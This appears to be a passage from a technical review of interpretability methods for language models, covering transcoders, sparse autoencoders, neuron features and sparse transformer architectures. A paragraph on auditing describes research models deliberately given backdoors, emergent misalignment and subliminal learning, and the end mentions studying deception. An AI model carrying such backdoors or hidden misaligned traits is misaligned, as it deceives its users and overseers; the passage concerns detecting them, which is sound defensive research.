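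For an auditor, the content of the reconstruction error matters more than its size. Omitting a rare behavior barely raises the average error, so training does little to make a dictionary represent it. Neurons leave no such error, because their contributions add up to exactly what the block adds to the stream. An explanation that leaves out weak activations does introduce an error, but the auditor at least knows which neurons were left out.

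### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, one general feature may split into several narrower ones. For example, a single feature for dogs might become separate features for several breeds. The number of concepts a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied, is more misleading. Suppose a layer represents animals with one direction and dogs with another at right angles to it. Text about a dog contains both, each at strength 1. The autoencoder has two ways to represent this exactly:

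| Active features | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One feature pointing halfway between the two directions | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second way has a lower penalty, so training favors it. The "animal" feature then fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, because the dog feature has absorbed the "animal" information for dogs. Someone who used the "animal" feature to find text about animals would miss every dog, even though "animals" would seem like a good description of the feature on most text. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see splitting or absorption in the transcoders they trained in the usual way, though some of their modified training methods could cause both.

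### Good scores on random networks

If high interpretability scores showed that a dictionary had found what a model learned, a dictionary trained on a model that had learned nothing should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pythia models. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of both versions.

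A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, it judged whether the tokens marked in passages were the ones on which the feature fired. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. When trained models received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, the scores were close to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

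The descriptions for the random models may have been accurate. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each token and passes some of that information along, so a feature that fires only on "dog" is easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

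### The same output from different parts

Even a dictionary with clear features and no reconstruction error might not describe how the original network works. The XOR network from earlier computes A − 2B, where A counts the inputs that are on and B detects when both are. A transcoder could learn these two features instead:

C = relu(x₁ − x₂)
D = relu(x₂ − x₁)
output = C + D

C means "only the first input is on" and D means "only the second is on." The transcoder's output is right for all four input combinations, and the descriptions of C and D are arguably clearer than those of the neurons. But they don't describe A or B, so someone who knew only C and D could not predict what would happen if A stopped working. On the unusual input of 3 and 0, the original network gives −1 and the transcoder gives 3.

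Comparing how the two outputs respond to small changes in the input can reveal the difference. With inputs of 0.9 and 0, both networks output 0.9. Raising the second input to 0.1 raises the original network's output to 1.0 but lowers the transcoder's to 0.8. For a real MLP block, a matrix called the Jacobian lists how every output coordinate responds to every input coordinate. The cosine similarity between two Jacobians is 1 if they agree up to a scaling factor and 0 if they are unrelated. For the two XOR networks at inputs of 0.9 and 0, it is exactly 0.

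Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for a late layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder and the MLP block. In the late layers, a few dozen of the block's own neurons, chosen for each token by activation strength, did at least as well. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a small number of features cannot reproduce the whole matrix. They also tested only small changes, so their result does not show how well the transcoder predicts the effect of a large intervention.

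### Features that turn out to be neurons

The part of the transcoder that did match the MLP block consisted mostly of copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They first needed a single input direction for each pole of a gated neuron, which has two sets of input weights. When the gate is wide open, the activation is roughly the product of the two weighted sums, u and g, and

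ug = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

A large positive activation therefore requires a large sum of u and g, and a large negative one requires a large difference between them. So the researchers used the sum of the two weight vectors for the positive pole and their difference for the negative pole.

They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its input direction and its output vector both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. These thresholds are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, where these vectors have 2,560 coordinates, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, neuron features formed a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

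The table gives their share in Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as the other features. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size because larger models have more neurons per layer while the dictionaries stay the same size. Across all the transcoders, neuron features accounted for 38 to 83 percent of activations, and for over half in most of them. They were much less common in early layers.

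The neuron features also behaved like their neurons. A neuron's activation usually predicted almost perfectly whether the matching feature would fire, although the feature fired only about a third as often. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of features that matched the 28 addition neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Of the eight features in Gemma 3 4B that most clearly track how far along a line of text the model is, seven followed the activation of a single neuron.

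Much of what researchers learned from transcoders about the late layers may therefore have been about neurons. Attribution graphs also suggest this. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the graph's features for all but one transcoder, and about 38 percent for that one.

### Which features come back in a second run?

A transcoder starts from random weights, and so does a sparse autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose had found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points disagree on most of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison by training pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

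| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

About 30 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary recurred when it was retrained, but only about 2 percent of those in the largest did. An explanation built from the other 98 percent would have to change with each retraining, even though the model had stayed the same. The 22,000 features that recurred in the largest dictionary only slightly outnumber the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

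Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP block, but their counts don't fully support this. Recurring features that don't match a neuron increase from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary to 11,500 in the largest, where they are the majority. Some of these may be real combinations of neurons. The researchers say they did not characterize such features in their JumpReLU transcoders, which also had many.

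Neuron features also accounted for only 13 to 25 percent of activations in these transcoders, compared with 64 percent in a public transcoder for a nearby layer of the same model. The cutoff for a match may have been slightly stricter, but the number of neurons a dictionary contains depends as much on how it was trained as on the model. In one of the TopK dictionaries, many of the features that did not match neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions. When training started from the neurons' directions instead, 92 percent of the features ended up close to a neuron, compared with 11 percent from a random start.

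### Using the neurons as the dictionary

If so many features are neurons, researchers could skip the second model and use the most strongly active neurons as the dictionary. Ye and colleagues tried this in 2025, in a paper whose title calls a transformer's own units "nearly as interpretable" as sparse autoencoders. They counted a neuron as an active feature when its activation passed a threshold. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, this method could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that circuits for subject–verb agreement built from neurons were as small as those built from learned features.

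Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the two kinds of parts in a replacement model. They kept only the strongest neuron activations in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned blocks at first reconstructed the original outputs less accurately than a constant average would have. To correct this, they trained a matrix for each layer that multiplies the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's output probabilities were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, than those of a model with transcoders. The result held for the other models they tested.

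The transcoders still reconstructed each block's output much more accurately. Both results can be true because later layers don't use everything a block adds. Suppose the real output is (1, 10) and later layers use only the first coordinate. A reconstruction of (1, 0) has a squared error of 100 but doesn't affect those layers. If the reconstruction is (0, 10) instead, the squared error is only 1, but the value they use is lost.

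The comparison favors the neurons in one respect, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the same KL divergence that they used as the score. The correction also changes what each neuron adds to the stream, so the replacement is not made only of the model's own parts. In Gemma 3 4B, the correction adds about 6.6 million numbers per layer. Another measure tracks how much of an attribution graph's influence passes through described units instead of error nodes. By that measure, Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons when only 10 to 100 units per token were active, but the simpler TopK transcoders did not.

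### What features still do better

Transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons on word pairs such as "social security." Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers that used one neuron distinguished the pair from its individual words fairly well, and those that used eight did so almost perfectly. But the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron essentially never contained the pair, while the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained it 75.6 percent of the time.

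The sparse-probing study found the same kind of mixing in 2023. Some dictionaries, but not all, give a word pair its own feature. For Qwen3-4B, the figure was 21.7 percent with a transcoder trained to work at many dictionary sizes and 2.6 percent with an ordinary TopK transcoder. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure was 20.1 percent for single neurons in the experts, without any dictionary.

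The result did not hold for broader concepts. On 113 classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment, code and toxicity, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the word pairs show that a neuron can pass such a test without being specific to the concept.

Features can also clarify a group of polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red," three such neurons in layer 22 are active. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. For one of these neurons, the activations that coincide with the red feature form a group separate from the neuron's unrelated uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features or they are merely convenient for the transcoder. A researcher could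 test this by checking whether later layers respond to the combination. Cammarata's account of the car circuit also depended on that question.

Their results mainly concern strong activations in dense models without chat training. They did not work out how features might recover the information in a neuron's weaker activations or in diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

### Detection, steering and auditing

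Many practical tasks require only one good unit for one concept. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used for such tasks without a dictionary or labeled examples. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activate each neuron, its automated description and its J-lens reading.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A trained classifier can combine information from many neurons, which helps when a concept is spread across them. The chosen neurons could therefore be most useful for detecting a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples to train a classifier.

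Shone and Dunlap found that adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behavior about as well as trained steering methods did. That is a modest standard, since Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had found that prompting a model worked better than all the existing steering methods they compared, including sparse autoencoders. But for explaining a network, it matters that the vector has the effect its description predicts, even if a prompt would have a stronger one.

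The auditing experiments used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems. These included backdoors; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap used their comparison of neurons before and after finetuning to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so descriptions written for the original model can still be useful afterward.

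Neurons have a practical advantage for finding what finetuning changed in a model. Finetuning normally leaves each neuron in the same place, so an auditor can compare the original and finetuned models directly. If the auditor trained a separate dictionary of features on each model, many features would differ even if finetuning had changed nothing. Using one dictionary for both avoids that problem, but a dictionary trained on the original model may have no feature for what finetuning added.

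## Can a model be trained so that its neurons are easier to explain?

Learned features re-express an existing model in clearer parts, but researchers can also train a model so that its own neurons are clearer from the start. This avoids reconstruction error, because the parts they explain are the ones the model uses. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that architecture can greatly affect how clear the neurons are in an image network. In language models, changes of this kind have usually made the model need more compute or left some of its concepts hidden.

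### Softmax linear units

One of the first attempts came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in each MLP block with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of weighted sums for all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest sums taking most of the total. The neurons therefore compete. If one neuron has a sum of 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps an activation of about 3.8. If a concept is spread evenly over the four neurons, with sums of 2, 2, 2 and 2, each activation falls to 0.5. Both lists have the same length as vectors before SoLU, but afterward the second is only about a quarter as long as the first. This gives the model a reason to put each concept on a single neuron.

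To test the result, some of the researchers looked at the text that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes per neuron to find a single rule that covered at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

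SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a step that rescales each layer's activations to a standard size removed this loss, but it probably also allowed neurons to mix concepts again. If SoLU shrinks the activations for a concept spread across many neurons to a quarter of their size, the rescaling can enlarge them again. A researcher sorted about a thousand examples by hand for one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right." Far more of the neuron's weak activations came from unrelated text after the rescaling than before it.

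Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the activations before the rescaling could wrongly think they understood everything. They later also became more pessimistic about their test, because it covered only strong activations. An architecture that rewards clean strong activations can do well on such a test even if its weak activations stay mixed.

### Removing most of the connections

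Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

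To measure how easy the models were to explain, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did it well:

1. Give every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream a switch. These are the circuit's nodes.
2. Use gradient descent to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task low. A node that is off stays at its average activation.
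3. Stop at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right token.
4. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and average the count over the tasks.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

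The clearest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

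This explanation is faithful on the task's examples and simple enough to check by hand. But the researchers fully worked out circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. When they checked the nodes on ordinary code, only some kept a single meaning. In a forum post, leogao (2025) called the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent." They are global in that each one covers all the examples of its task, but 20 circuits don't cover everything the model does.

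Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computing a "terrible cost" and says the circuits are so clean that he accepts the downside of having to train a new model.

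### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the full model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then applied the pruning method to a task the model had never learned, continuing prompts like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he," took about 10 nodes.

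Pruning can create new behavior by removing nodes that suppressed it. Suppose one node adds 2 to the score of "when" and another subtracts 5. The full model won't predict "when," but a pruned model without the second node might.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him." If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it must have been using the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times on opposite-gender sentences, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second name, so they gave the wrong answer whenever the genders matched.

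Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may be more faithful. A commenter on the post suspects that recent work on neuron circuits has a similar problem, because researchers who remove many neurons at once can pick a set whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the worst choice.

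One of Gao and colleagues' circuits did pass a harder test, by predicting mistakes in the full, unpruned model. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]" by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Over 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But over 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with "]" instead of "]]". The full model made this mistake. It also closed a flat list with "]]" when the researchers put extra open brackets in a comment before the list.

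### Describing single weights on all kinds of text

Researchers can also study what each surviving weight does wherever it affects the model's predictions, without choosing tasks first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

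To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function said it mattered:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight only in the described places gives a loss of 2.002, that recovers 80 percent of the damage. A second test kept the weight everywhere except the described places. A function passed if the first test recovered at least 75 percent of the damage, the second recovered at most 25 percent, and the function applied to no more than half of all tokens.

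| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. They depend heavily on which language model writes the functions, but the four models ranked in the same order with every language model the researchers tried.

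Describing individual weights comes closer to a global account than studying a set of tasks does, and it can show how a neuron works. One neuron in the Python model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of those weights may have roles that a function of nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

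### Eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Their model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and every layer keeps only its eight strongest activations on each token:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The five layers together therefore use at most 40 neurons per token. At one minute per description, a person could read about all of them in 40 minutes, compared with about 230 hours for the neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs. This comparison favors the Sparse Transformer because it learned only from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

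To check whether the neurons were monosemantic, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons and use each description to predict which of 20 new excerpts activated the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for a dense model with as many neurons. Guessing would give 50 percent. As in Goodfire's test with random text, a description that was too broad could still score well.

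Korznikov and colleagues then traced the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to," which the model continues with "eat" 98 percent of the time. They found a circuit of 11 neurons. Some neurons in the first layer fire on "for," "something" and "to." Others in the first two layers represent a named character and hunger, and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat." The probability of "eat" was about 94 percent with only these neurons active and about 19 percent with only these removed. Dividing each by the original probability gives a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2.

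They also set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, which made "eat" less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. This fits the neuron's label, but a ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, so the test put the model in a state it can't reach by itself.

The researchers repeated the search for 15 other prompts. Including "eat," 15 of the 16 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12. The completeness scores varied much more:

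| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| read | 10 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror," but the model does almost as well without them, so it must have other ways to predict the word. Each circuit also explains only one prompt, which is narrower than the tasks used for weight-sparse models. The search chose neurons by how well they reproduced the answer with the others set to zero, so Drori's objection may apply here too.

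The Sparse Transformer seems much cheaper than a weight-sparse model. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different numbers of neurons and fitted the formula

loss = 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. Their main model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for larger models or more varied text.

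### From small models to ordinary ones

An easily explained small model could still be useful if ordinary models worked in a similar way. Gao and colleagues found one sign that they might. Studying the sparse circuit led them to test dense models of similar ability on long nested lists, and those models also failed to close the lists correctly. The mistake could have a different cause in the dense models.

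They also trained a sparse model together with a four-layer dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they found a unit that tracks the type of quotation mark, changed its activation from the value for a double quote to the value for a single quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models' representations correspond in these two cases, but not that the dense model contains the same circuits.

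Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, training a dense layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons in the middle layer of their model. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. The four sparse neurons with the most influence on one dense neuron responded to "own," "they," "together" and "upon," which have no obvious connection.

The superposition hypothesis predicts this when a layer has too few neurons, and this is harder to explain as one concept spreading to its neighbors. But the dense layer had to copy concepts that another model had already separated. An ordinary model learns its own concepts during training and might learn broader ones that fit its neurons. The figure of 150 may also be too high, because it is based on which neurons were active at the same time, and two neurons can be active together without one substituting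 for the other.

The Sparse Transformer can also be used to check methods meant for ordinary models, since its real parts are known. The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, each with exactly as many features as the layer has neurons. On average, a neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder feature and 0.46 with the closest autoencoder feature. This supports using transcoders to study MLP blocks, but the transcoder recovered the neurons imperfectly even under nearly ideal conditions.

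Size remains the main obstacle. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, weight-sparse models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a comment on leogao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a leading model completely in this way. They suggest training a sparse model, with bridges to a large one, on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. An auditor could then study how the large model handles those tasks, but the rest of its behavior would remain unexplained.
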